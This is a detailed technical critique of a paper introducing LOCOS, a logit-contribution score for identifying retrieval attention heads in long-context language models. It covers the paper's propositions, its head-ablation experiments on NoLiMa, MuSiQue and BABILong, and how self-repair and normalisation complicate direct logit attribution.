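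Even if one position dominates each head's attention, the two scores rank heads identically only if the heads that pass the copy test also have similar attention weights. Gema and colleagues say that the first assumption is enough, which doesn't quite follow. In a text of 3,000 tokens, a head that gives "Yuki" 0.3 of its attention may give every other token less than 0.001. That head satisfies the assumption, and so does a head that gives "Yuki" 0.9. The copy-paste score treats them as equal, while LOCOS gives the second head three times the score of the first.

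The paper predicts from these derivations that LOCOS and the copy-paste score should rank heads similarly on plain needle tests and differently on NoLiMa. Its evidence is that copy-paste scores collapse on NoLiMa and that disabling the heads LOCOS selects does more damage there. Neither finding compares the two rankings on plain needle tests, and the needle-length ceiling could explain much of the collapse.

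### Two incompatible descriptions of copying

The paper gives two contradictory descriptions of copying heads. After Proposition 1, it defines a head that copies literally as one that writes equally from every position. In Proposition 2, a copying head writes toward the answer only from positions that hold the answer token.

Suppose the needle is "Mia keeps the spare key under the blue flower pot" and the model is about to generate "blue". A copying head writes toward whichever word it reads, so it writes toward "blue" when it reads "blue" and toward "spare" when it reads "spare", which matches Proposition 2. To satisfy Proposition 1, it would have to write toward "blue" equally strongly when it reads "spare", "key" or any word in the haystack.

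Such a head couldn't retrieve anything by its direct effect on the answer. Its total contribution is

$$\sum_j \phi_j = \lVert u_y \rVert^2 \, c \sum_j \alpha_j = \lVert u_y \rVert^2 \, c$$

because the attention weights add up to 1. The total stays the same whether the head attends to the needle, the haystack or an attention sink. Under Proposition 1's assumption, then, LOCOS agrees with attention in exactly the case where attention makes no difference to the answer's logit.

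The algebra of Proposition 1 is correct, but the explanation after it is mistaken. The paper argues that an induction head writes "the next token" regardless of which earlier match it found, and that $u_y \cdot W_O v_j$ has the same value wherever $v_j$ encodes the answer token. This is reasonable, but it covers only the positions that hold the answer, and the proposition requires the same value at all positions.

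Elhage and colleagues' work on one-layer models supports Proposition 2's description. Once the attention weight is fixed, the effect of attending to a token depends only on that token. In deeper models, what a head writes is less closely tied to the token it attends to.

The contradiction affects only the paper's explanation of why attention scores work on plain needle tests, not the LOCOS formula or the measured scores.

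### What a negative score means

Gema and colleagues keep negative scores rather than setting them to zero. They interpret a negative score to mean that the head promotes the answer mainly from outside the needle, perhaps because of general associations. But a head can also score below zero by reading the needle and suppressing the answer. Under the paper's Proposition 1, this happens when a head with a negative $c$ gives the needle more than its share of attention.

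Two made-up heads, again with a 12-token needle and 3,000 tokens in all, get the same score:

| Head | Contribution from the needle | Contribution from elsewhere | Scaled to 12 tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppresses the answer from the needle | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Promotes the answer from elsewhere | 0 | 249 | 1 | −1 |

Suppression seems the more likely cause of a strongly negative score. To reach −1 without suppression, a head has to contribute at least 249 from the rest of the text. Since its attention can't add up to more than 1, its writes toward the answer would have to average at least 249 per unit of attention, about 15 times as strong as the write from "Kiasma" in the paper's example. This isn't proof, because real models differ in scale, but the required ratio of 249 to 1 holds at any scale. Scores just below zero could easily come from either suppression or the rest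 of the text.

Some attention heads suppress the words they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one in GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, this head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers may predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. The researchers calculated from the model's weights how the head would change the logits if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most.

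On a needle test, a head like this could attend to "Yuki" once other heads had made "Yuki" the likely answer. The token it attends to most would then be the token the model generates, so the copy-paste score would give it full credit for retrieval, while LOCOS would give it a negative score.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports similar behaviour in three models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers picked the head that most increased its preference for the correct name over a name repeated in the prompt. These heads put 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53 of their attention on the second occurrence of the repeated name and lowered that name's logit by 6.22, 2.10 and 7.27. This helped because the repeated name was the wrong answer, but on NoLiMa the same behaviour could suppress the right answer.

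Suppression can also depend on what a head reads. For each of six combinations of model and task, Wang kept the strongest suppressing head's attention weights fixed and shuffled the value vectors among the positions. This removed 52% to 83% of the head's negative contribution. Most suppressing heads got most of their contribution from the examples and the query, even though they attended less to the example labels than the supporting heads did, and more to commas and spaces.

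Publishing $\Phi^+$ and $\Phi^-$ separately would show what a negative score means for each head. If $\Phi^+$ is negative, the head on balance suppresses the answer from the needle. If $\Phi^+$ is positive but smaller than $\Phi^-$, the head promotes the answer from the needle, but less than it does from an average passage elsewhere. Gema and colleagues use the 50 lowest-scoring heads in each model as a control group, assuming that these heads promote the answer from outside the needle. All of them have negative scores, but that alone doesn't confirm the assumption.

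## What happened when the heads found by logit contribution were disabled

A LOCOS score measures how strongly a head's output promotes the answer, but the model may not depend on that head. Gema and colleagues therefore disabled the highest-scoring heads in six open models from 2025: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B. They selected the heads on NoLiMa texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, disabled between 5 and 50 of them, and tested the models on 800 other NoLiMa trials.

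### Results on NoLiMa

They scored the responses with ROUGE-L, which is the length of the longest series of words that the response and the correct answer share in the same order, ignoring any words in between, divided by the length of the correct answer. If the correct answer is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park" and the model writes "eat a big sandwich in the park", the response contains five of the answer's six words in order, so it scores 0.83. When the correct answer is a one-word name, the score is 1 if the name appears in the response and 0 if it doesn't, so the average score is the share of correct responses.

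| Heads disabled in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L | Correct out of 800, if every answer is one word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.401 | 321 |
| Top 50 by copy-paste score | 0.292 | 234 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 | 0 |

With its top 50 LOCOS heads disabled (4.3% of its 1,152 heads), the model apparently never named the right character. Even one correct answer in 800 would have shown up as a score of 0.001. Disabling 50 LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero in five of the six models.

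The gap between 0.292 and zero is far too large to be chance, but it has more than one possible cause. Gema and colleagues selected these copy-paste heads on plain needle tests, while the LOCOS heads were selected on NoLiMa, so the two lists differ in both the texts and the score used to find them. NoLiMa also has only 58 pairs of questions and needles, so separate trials can have a lot in common. A head that happens to suit those needles would do well in both selection and testing.

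### Averaging the query

Gema and colleagues call their intervention mean ablation. That usually means replacing a head's output with its average, as Feucht and colleagues did with induction heads. Here, they replace the head's query instead. They average the query over all the tokens in a trial, then average the results over 50 trials that the model got right. When they run the test, they insert this fixed vector $\bar q$ at every position, just before the step that encodes position. The keys, the values and the output matrix stay as they were. Leaving out the position encoding, the head now writes

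$$h' = W_O \sum_j \alpha'_j v_j, \qquad \alpha'_j = \frac{\exp(\bar q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_i \exp(\bar q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

The head can no longer change which tokens it attends to based on the question or the word the model is about to produce. Its OV circuit still works, so it passes on information from whatever tokens it now attends to. The experiment therefore tests whether the model depends on the head's selective attention.

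A head that can no longer attend selectively normally loses its contribution to the answer's logit too. The made-up head in the first section gave "Yuki" 0.20 of its attention, which added 1.2 to the "Yuki" logit. If the head spread its attention evenly over 3,000 tokens, that contribution would fall to (1.2/0.20)/3,000, or 0.002. But the head would also lose the other information it had been reading from the needle, including information that only later heads use. The result therefore can't show that the head mattered because it raised the answer's logit.

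A more direct test would leave the attention weights alone and remove only the part of the output that lies along the answer's direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{u_y \cdot h}{\lVert u_y \rVert^2}\, u_y$$

If the model then failed as badly as before, the cause would probably be the loss of the output that LOCOS measures. If it still answered correctly, the heads would matter mainly for their other output. Later layers can also use the answer's direction, so this test wouldn't completely isolate the direct contribution, but it would come much closer.

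The paper also describes the effect of its intervention inaccurately. Gema and colleagues say that attention becomes independent of content and roughly uniform because the query is the same everywhere, but the keys still depend on the text. The average query comes mostly from haystack tokens, and many heads attend to an attention sink on most tokens, so the average query of such a head probably still points to the sink. The disabled head would then write very little, whereas with uniform attention it would write an average of the entire text, which could disturb later layers. According to the implementation appendix, however, the software sets the queries to zero. That does make attention uniform, because every score before the softmax is then zero, but it is a different intervention from averaging the queries.

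LOCOS measures heads only while the model generates the answer, but the intervention disables them at every position, including while the model reads the needle and the question. Some of the damage could come from that earlier stage. Li and colleagues found that masking retrieval heads only during the answer did much less harm than masking them throughout. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how models count items in long texts, limits its ablation in this way. It sets the outputs of selected heads to zero from a chosen token onwards, which does not affect how the model reads the earlier text. The same ablation on NoLiMa would show how much of the collapse occurs at the steps that LOCOS scores.

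### Leaving out the write

To find out whether the OV circuit improves the ranking, Gema and colleagues compared LOCOS with a control that uses the same comparison between positions but only the attention weights:

$$M^+ - \frac{n}{N-n} M^-$$

As before, $M^+$ is the head's attention to the $n$ needle tokens and $M^-$ is its attention to the other $N - n$ positions. Only the factor $u_y \cdot W_O v_j$ is missing. This makes the comparison much cleaner than the comparison with copy-paste heads, which also changes the texts and the counting method.

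Gemma-3-27B is the exception to the general advantage of LOCOS. Disabling a few heads with the highest LOCOS scores did more damage to this model than disabling a few chosen by attention alone, but with larger numbers of heads, the attention-only list did more damage. So considering what a head writes seems to help pick out the first few heads but to rank the later ones badly.

One possible reason is that some heads read the needle and pass on information that only becomes a name in a later layer. Attention alone can find these heads, but LOCOS scores them low. The intervention suits the attention-only control because it removes everything a head reads from the needle, whichever direction the head writes in. Gema and colleagues conclude that, in this model, attention is a better guide to which heads matter than any of their estimates of what a head writes. That conclusion fits the results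 for the longer lists but not the short ones. Their attempt to correct the estimate for later layers closed much of the gap for long lists but made the first choices worse.

The result also limits how strongly one can state the paper's main finding. The abstract on the ICML conference page says that disabling the heads LOCOS finds causes a collapse with fewer heads than "every attention-based baseline". Another version of the abstract compares LOCOS only with "prior attention-based detections". The second wording is safer because it leaves out the attention-only control, which isn't an earlier method and does so well on Gemma-3-27B.

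### Disabling the lowest-scoring heads

Disabling up to 50 of the lowest-scoring heads left NoLiMa scores near their normal level in all six models, so replacing the queries of 50 heads doesn't by itself ruin a model.

Gema and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that writing toward the answer from outside the needle isn't enough to make a head matter. But negative scores can also come from suppression. If the bottom 50 heads included many strong suppressors, disabling them should have improved accuracy noticeably, and it didn't. Perhaps most of these heads have little effect of either kind, since in every model a few heads have large positive scores and the great majority score close to zero.

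A better control would disable the heads with the largest positive contributions from outside the needle, whatever their overall scores. Such heads may not be hard to find, since one in the paper's worked example contributes 58.3 from outside the needle. If disabling them did no harm, that would support the comparison between positions much more directly.

The location of the heads matters too. When Gema and colleagues averaged the scores of heads that share keys and values, the ten highest-scoring groups in Qwen3-8B were all in layers 29 to 34 of 36. Heads chosen at random from the whole model mostly come from earlier layers, where disabling them may have different effects. Layers 29 to 34 have 192 heads, so one could disable random sets of 50 of them and see whether accuracy falls as far.

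### Stored knowledge and arithmetic

A model that gets no answers right might have lost its ability to retrieve, or it might be producing nonsense. To distinguish these cases, Gema and colleagues gave the models three tasks that don't require a passage: answering factual questions from the PopQA dataset, naming the country a city is in, and adding or subtracting two numbers. Accuracy on these tasks stayed near normal with the top LOCOS heads disabled.

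A dissociation score, $DS(k)$, summarises this. It is high when disabling $k$ heads damages retrieval much more than it damages the other tasks. The four scoring methods were each compared at the number of heads where this score peaked. In every model, LOCOS had the highest peak.

These tests are good evidence against general damage. The arithmetic is particularly useful because the model has to carry two numbers from the prompt to its answer. It evidently still can, so it hasn't completely lost the ability to read from context. The in-context heads of Kahardipraja and colleagues were less specific, since the models also needed them when there was no passage, but the results can't be compared directly because the models, questions and interventions were different.

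The dissociation score adds less information than it seems to, because it mostly repeats the measurement of damage to retrieval when the other tasks stay near their normal level. The method that damages retrieval most will then have the highest score. Choosing the best $k$ for each method after seeing the results also makes all the peaks look somewhat better than they would on new data.

None of the three tasks requires the model to use a long text, either. A head that helps the model keep track of distant text in general, without retrieving any particular fact, would pass all three. One could check for this by disabling the heads and measuring how well the model predicts the later chapters of a book, excluding names and phrases it could copy from earlier chapters.

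### Damage to literal retrieval

Gema and colleagues then disabled the same heads, chosen using NoLiMa, and gave the models plain needle tests. Accuracy fell in five of the six models. All six lost less accuracy than on NoLiMa, and the gap grew as more heads were disabled.

They attribute this to two kinds of head in the list. Some write toward the answer on both tests, so disabling them hurts performance on both. Others do so only on NoLiMa, which would explain the larger drop there. On this view, the second kind are the non-literal heads that a copy test misses.

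The results are compatible with this, but they would look much the same if every head on the list were an ordinary copying head. NoLiMa is harder than a plain needle test, so a model can tolerate less damage. Qwen3-8B fails most NoLiMa questions even when no heads are disabled. On a plain needle test, the question and the passage share wording, which gives the remaining heads an easy way to find the passage. Disabling 20 copying heads might therefore greatly reduce a model's NoLiMa score without changing its score on the plain test.

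ROUGE-L also treats the two tests differently, because a sentence can earn partial credit and a one-word name can't. Suppose the correct answer is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day" and the model, unable to retrieve the needle, suggests "visit a park on a sunny day". That response contains six of the correct answer's ten words in the right order, so it scores 0.6 without mentioning the sandwich or naming the park. Asking for one-word answers on both tests would remove this difference.

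Separating the two kinds of head requires examining heads individually. If the paper's explanation is right, some heads should have high LOCOS scores on NoLiMa and near-zero scores on plain needle tests. Disabling only those heads should then lower performance on NoLiMa and leave plain retrieval intact. Yin and Steinhardt used a similar approach when they excluded heads identified by both induction and function-vector scores.

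### Why the copy-paste score fell on NoLiMa

The main evidence that copy tests overlook non-literal heads is that the highest average copy-paste score of any head was 0.97 on plain needle tests but only 0.03 on NoLiMa. Gema and colleagues attribute the drop to the scoring rule rather than a change in how the heads retrieve. They argue that the token a head attends to rarely matches the token the model generates because the question doesn't use the needle's words.

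That is a real possibility for heads that read "House" and write toward "Yuki". If the best retrieval heads mostly work like this, we should expect a low score.

But the paper's reason doesn't establish that they do, because Modarressi and colleagues kept the answer in the needle. A head that attends to "Yuki" as the model writes the name passes the copy test no matter how indirect the question is. The scoring rule may well have caused the drop, but it could have done so in more ordinary ways.

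The most obvious is the needle-length ceiling, which limits a perfect copying head to about 0.09 on the opera house example if Gema and colleagues kept the original denominator. Another question is whether they averaged over all trials or only the correct ones. With Qwen3-8B's accuracy of about 40%, counting the failures as zero would lower the ceiling again:

| Situation | Highest possible average score |
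|---|---|
| The model repeats the whole needle | 1.00 |
| The model gives a one-token name from an 11-token needle | 0.09 |
| The same, with 60% of trials wrong and counted as zero | 0.04 |

So a head that copied the name perfectly in every successful trial could score as little as 0.04, and the observed 0.03 would be close to the maximum. If the scores covered only correct trials, as they did for LOCOS, the maximum would explain the drop from 0.97 to 0.09, but not the further threefold drop to 0.03. Needles and names of other lengths would change these numbers somewhat.

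Attention sinks might account for some of the remainder, and so might tokenisation. Many tokenisers treat a word with a space before it as a different token from the same word without one. The model could read " Yuki" in the middle of the needle, begin its answer with "Yuki", and fail a test that requires identical tokens, even though both tokens mean the same thing.

The paper mentions that disabling the top heads by this measure had no causal effect. The ceiling can't explain this, because dividing every head's score by the same needle length makes the scores smaller without changing their order. The result suggests that the ranking itself was wrong. Heads that read "House" could cause this, and so could the tokenisation problem. If the true copying heads get no credit for the name, the top scores might go to heads that match incidental words, such as the "to" in the reply "Yuki has been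 to Dresden", which also occurs in the needle.

A few checks would settle most of this. One could recompute the score, ignoring spaces when comparing tokens and dividing by the number of needle tokens in the model's answer, to see how far it recovers. One could also list the words that the top LOCOS heads attend to when the model produces the name. If the heads mostly attend to the name, they are copying heads that the original score missed. If they mostly attend to the landmark, Gema and colleagues are right.

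Until someone does this, "non-literal" describes NoLiMa's questions better than it describes the heads. LOCOS measures heads when the model produces the name, which the model can copy verbatim. The heads that made the connection with Dresden may have acted earlier, without directly raising any name's logit.

### MuSiQue and BABILong

The same heads also matter on tasks that Gema and colleagues didn't use to find them, at least in some models. They tested MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and two tasks from BABILong, where the model has to say where an object is after people pick up objects and move between rooms. Unrelated text interrupts the story. In the paper's example, Daniel picks up a football, drops it, picks it up again and goes to the kitchen. The text names several other rooms, so copying any room mentioned near Daniel's name wouldn't be enough.

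On Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Disabling random heads changed accuracy by less than 0.05 on both. BABILong answers come from a small set of rooms, so some of the remaining 0.20 may be from guessing. The MuSiQue result is more informative than the earlier one from Wu and colleagues, whose model scored so low with all its heads working that its accuracy could not fall much further.

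The picture is less clear across all six models. With two benchmarks each, there are 12 comparisons:

| Result of disabling 50 heads | Comparisons out of 12 |
|---|---|
| LOCOS heads caused the largest drop | 6 |
| LOCOS heads reduced accuracy by at least 0.10 | 8 |
| Random heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 | 11 |

Disabling LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in half the comparisons, which isn't much of an advantage when the copy-paste score is the only serious competitor. The more effective method also differed between the two benchmarks. On MuSiQue, disabling copy-paste heads hurt performance more than disabling LOCOS heads in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. On BABILong, disabling LOCOS heads lowered accuracy in every model, while disabling copy-paste heads slightly raised it in Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

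Gema and colleagues suggest that MuSiQue draws on both literal and non-literal retrieval. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why copy-paste heads matter more in Gemma and OLMo and less in Qwen, even though the questions are the same. The models may distribute retrieval differently across their heads. LOCOS may also rank heads less accurately in Gemma and OLMo, as the attention-only control suggests for Gemma-3-27B.

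Neither benchmark shows what the heads write, because the answer is usually in the text on both. The word "kitchen" is in the story, and the model has to work out which room to copy. A stricter test would require an answer that doesn't appear in the text, such as a translation or a judgement about whether a claim is true. If LOCOS heads mattered more than copying heads on that test, it would be much harder to argue that they are just copying heads. LOCOS would need some adjustment for true-or-false questions, though, because a head may make "true" more likely for reasons unrelated to the passage.

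### Comparisons with stronger methods

Gema and colleagues didn't compare LOCOS with two of its strongest competitors, the query-focused score of Zhang and colleagues and the relevance propagation of Kahardipraja and colleagues. Both beat the copy-paste score easily on their own tests, so LOCOS beating it on NoLiMa doesn't show which of the three is best.

A comparison with QRHeads would be especially useful because they respond to the question, before the answer begins, when the model might connect Dresden with the opera house. If disabling QRHeads did more damage than disabling LOCOS heads, finding the passage would seem to be the harder part of the task. A comparison with relevance propagation would also help because it can count the contribution of a head whose output reaches the answer through other heads. The researchers should use the same NoLiMa trials for each method, select the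 same number of heads, and disable them in the same way.

Longer texts would also be worth testing, since 5,000 tokens is short for models that can process more than 100,000. *HeadMem* (2026), which uses retrieval heads to build a compact memory of a text, includes NoLiMa tests on Llama-3.1-8B at 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The same lengths would suit LOCOS, although NoLiMa gets so difficult at greater lengths that a model might answer too few questions correctly to give reliable scores. Selecting heads on short texts and disabling them on long ones would avoid that problem.

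No independent group appears to have replicated the LOCOS experiments as of early December 2026. Gema and colleagues have released their code, so a replication should be fairly easy. They propose using LOCOS in place of the copy-paste score to decide which heads keep a full cache, or which heads to disable in methods like RetMask, but they haven't tried either. Both experiments would test the ranking without relying on the averaged query. The cache experiment would be more demanding, because the model would have to keep answering correctly with most of its other heads restricted.

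## When a direct projection onto the answer misleads

LOCOS projects the vector a head writes directly onto the answer's unembedding direction. But later heads and feed-forward layers also process that vector before the model produces a token, and the projection doesn't measure the effect of that processing. This might be why, in Gemma-3-27B, heads chosen by attention alone did more damage than heads chosen by LOCOS when the lists were longer.

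### What later layers do to a write

Three made-up heads in early layers show how far a direct contribution can be from a head's full effect:

| What later layers do with the head's write | Direct contribution to "Yuki" | Later layers' response | Fall in the "Yuki" logit after removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A later head reads it and writes 90% of it back with the opposite sign | 3 | −2.7 | 0.3 |
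| A feed-forward layer converts it into the name | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first two heads have the same direct contribution, but removing the second has only a tenth of the effect of removing the first. The third head has no direct contribution.

The third case occurs in practice. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, describes late heads that made zero direct contribution in a Gemma model. Disabling them still changed how strongly the model preferred the sign it had written, because they acted through later feed-forward layers. The effects were small, and disabling any single head never changed an answer.

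### Final normalisation and competing tokens

Removing a head can change the other components' contributions even if no later layer responds, because the final normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's length. Removing a helpful head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows.

Suppose the logit for "Yuki" is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes the other contributions grow by 2%. The logit then falls to 9.5 × 1.02, or 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured this kind of error in a GPT-2 model. On average, the projection differed from a head's actual direct effect by 49% of that effect. In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without normalisation, the error was zero.

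But the answer depends on the gap between "Yuki" and its competitors, and normalisation changes that gap less. If "Mia" started at 8, it would rise to 8.16, and "Yuki"'s lead would fall from 2 to 1.53. This loss of 0.47 is close to the head's direct contribution. Normalisation can therefore seem important when researchers measure one logit and unimportant when they measure the difference between two.

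Normalisation can change how LOCOS ranks heads at a given step, because models multiply each dimension by its own learned gain. Gema and colleagues argue that it doesn't affect the ranking because it rescales all heads alike, but that is true only of the division step. Suppose the answer's direction is (1, 1) and the gains are 2 and 0.5. A head that writes (1, 0) contributes 1 without the gains and 2 with them, while a head that writes (0, 2) contributes 2 without them and 1 with them, so the ranking reverses. Including the gains in the unembedding direction avoids this, but the paper's formula leaves them out.

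### An erased contribution in a four-layer model

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head whose output later heads erase almost completely. To follow the output $h$ of a head through the network, they calculated how much of it remained in the residual stream $x$:

$$\frac{x \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

A measure of 1 means a head's output is fully present, and 0 means it's gone. For one head in the first layer, the measure stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention heads reduced it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the output. When the researchers subtracted the first-layer head's output from what those six heads read as values, the measure stayed at 0.91 instead of falling to 0.12, so the six heads erased the output because they had read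 it.

This makes direct logit attribution misleading. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the first head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution barely changed. The head produced much the same vector whatever its input, and that vector happened to point toward "bottom".

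Using NoLiMa partly protects LOCOS from this error, because the correct name varies between examples and a head that always writes toward the same name scores low on average. But LOCOS can still give a high score to a head that writes toward whichever name it reads, even if a later head erases that output.

### Name movers and their backups

The best-known case of heads responding to one another comes from GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". Over many such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The researchers traced most of this ability to 26 heads.

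Three name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name-mover heads also attend to names but lower the logits of those names. S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John". S-inhibition heads matter because they change where later heads attend, and projecting their own output onto "Mary" doesn't measure this effect.

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to contribute. The researchers called the eight with the largest direct effects backup name movers. Before the ablation, two of these had attended to both names equally and copied both. A score based on only one name's logit would overrate heads like these two.

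### Copy suppression and self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of it in this task. One of them is the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied. If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", that head has less to suppress, which offsets part of the lost support for "Mary". Copy suppression explained 76.9% of that head's effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text.

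Self-repair also occurs outside this task. In several model families, Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from unrelated text. Later layers often made up some of the loss, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last feed-forward layer often restored at least 10% of what one head had contributed. Many of these neurons had been partly cancelling the head's output, and they cancelled less once that output was replaced.

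Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that changes in normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation. The experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the discrepancy is that Rushing and Nanda measured the correct token's logit, while Ahmad and colleagues measured the gap between two sets of answers.

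Ahmad and colleagues also question whether backups are really dormant until something fails. Instead of deleting a component, they varied its signal $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to a true-or-false judgement:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A negative slope means the component contributes more as the signal gets weaker. If $\text{own}_r$ is 2 and $\gamma_r$ is −2, the component contributes nothing in the normal model and 2 when the signal is absent. It responds to the signal in the normal model too, although it looks like a backup that switches on only when the signal is absent.

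The straight-line fits are good evidence against a sudden switch for these components. They don't show that all self-repair works this way, because the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

### How much larger models compensate

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair on the Mary-and-John task in Pythia models of different sizes. They found retrieval heads with a version of the copy-paste score, then disabled enough of them that the correct name's lead should have fallen by about 0.8, based on the heads' direct contributions. The table shows how far the lead actually fell. In the last two columns, the researchers held other heads at their normal outputs to stop them from compensating.

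| Model | Direct contribution removed | Actual fall | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, disabling the retrieval heads slightly improved the lead, so an ordinary ablation would have made the heads look useless. When compensation was blocked in the two smallest, the lead fell by about as much as predicted from the heads' direct contributions. In those two models, the projection was a better guide to what the heads had supplied than the ordinary ablation was.

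The larger models compensated for much less of the loss, partly because their copy-suppression heads were weaker and had less suppression to release. If this trend holds for the 8- to 32-billion-parameter models that Gema and colleagues tested, self-repair should hide less of a head's contribution in them. That's uncertain, because Gupta and colleagues used older models and one-sentence prompts. Blocking compensation can also do damage of its own, which may be why the lead fell by twice the predicted amount in the 2.8B model.

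### Where LOCOS heads are located

A direct projection should be most accurate near the output, where fewer layers can alter what a head writes. It may therefore favour late heads whether or not they do more of the retrieval. Gema and colleagues averaged LOCOS scores over heads that share keys and values and located the ten highest-scoring groups in each model:

| Model | Number of layers | Layers of the top ten groups (counting from 0) |
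|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 29–34 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 30–38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 54–62 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 41–53 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 64 | 27–57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 0–47 |

The late-layer pattern is clear in the Qwen models and Gemma-3-27B but not in the other two. It also depends on the score, since the heads with the highest copy-paste scores are spread over a wider range of layers.

### The tuned-lens check

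To test whether the projection caused the late-layer pattern, Gema and colleagues repeated the analysis of Gemma-3-27B with a tuned lens. This is a learned matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector for each layer $l$, fitted so that the residual stream at that layer predicts the model's final output as closely as possible. The constant cancels when LOCOS compares the needle with the rest of the text, so the corrected contribution is

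$$\phi_j^{\text{lens}} = \alpha_j \, (u_y \cdot A_l W_O v_j)$$

High scores were still concentrated in layers 35 to 60. Two heads in layer 11 also scored highly, though they weren't among the top heads by the original projection. The researchers think these may be early retrieval heads. Disabling just these two would show whether the model relies on them.

The missing lens correction only partly explains why ranking heads by attention alone worked better than LOCOS in this model. Disabling 20 heads lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118 with the attention-only list and to 0.369 with the LOCOS list. Adding the lens to LOCOS closed much of the gap for the longest lists, but for short lists, disabling the heads chosen by the original LOCOS ranking did more damage. If the missing correction were the whole problem, the lens should have helped at every length.

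The lens can't represent a feed-forward layer that transforms a head's output nonlinearly, as the paper acknowledges. Gema and colleagues think the lens can account for later heads, but this holds only if those heads' attention weights stay fixed, and the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work by changing attention weights. The lens also learns which directions predict the output, and some of these may accompany the answer without causing it.

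### LOCOS compared with single-head patching

Activation patching includes all of these later responses. Gema and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B once with the needle and once with the needle removed or scrambled. They then inserted one head's output from the first run into the second and measured how much this raised the correct token $y$ relative to the strongest wrong token $r$:

$$\text{CA}(h) = (\ell_y - \ell_r)_{\text{patched}} - (\ell_y - \ell_r)_{\text{corrupted}}$$

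Here $\ell$ is a logit. The top ten heads by this measure were mostly different from the top ten by LOCOS:

| Model | Heads in both top tens | Layers by LOCOS | Layers by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 29–34 | 22–35, mostly 33–35 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 0, 35, 41 and 47 | 35–45, mostly near 41 |

Two random sets of ten heads from layers 29 to 34 of Qwen3-8B would share about 0.5 heads on average, so an overlap of two is better than chance but not by much. Some of the disagreement may arise because patching compares the answer with a competitor and uses only the answer's first token, while LOCOS uses the answer's logit alone and averages over all its tokens.

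Patching into a run without the needle also favours late heads. This weakens the patching results as evidence that the late-layer pattern is real, though Gema and colleagues take them as confirmation. A late head's output may already contain "Yuki", so inserting it can produce the answer. An early head that helps later heads find the needle can't do so if the needle isn't there.

### The heads in layer 0

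The clearest disagreement concerns several heads in the first layer of Gemma-3-12B, which LOCOS ranks highly and patching doesn't. Gema and colleagues offer two explanations and say that they can't decide between them:

1. The high scores are an artefact. The heads write toward the answer, but later layers cancel the write or fail to pass it on.
2. The heads belong to a distributed circuit. Disabling any one of them has little effect because parallel paths compensate, so a test of single heads underrates them.

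The second explanation, that the heads can replace one another, doesn't match the experiment. Patching inserted a head's output instead of disabling the head, so if several heads can each supply the answer, inserting the output of one should be enough. Patching would miss these heads if they only worked together, but then they couldn't replace one another.

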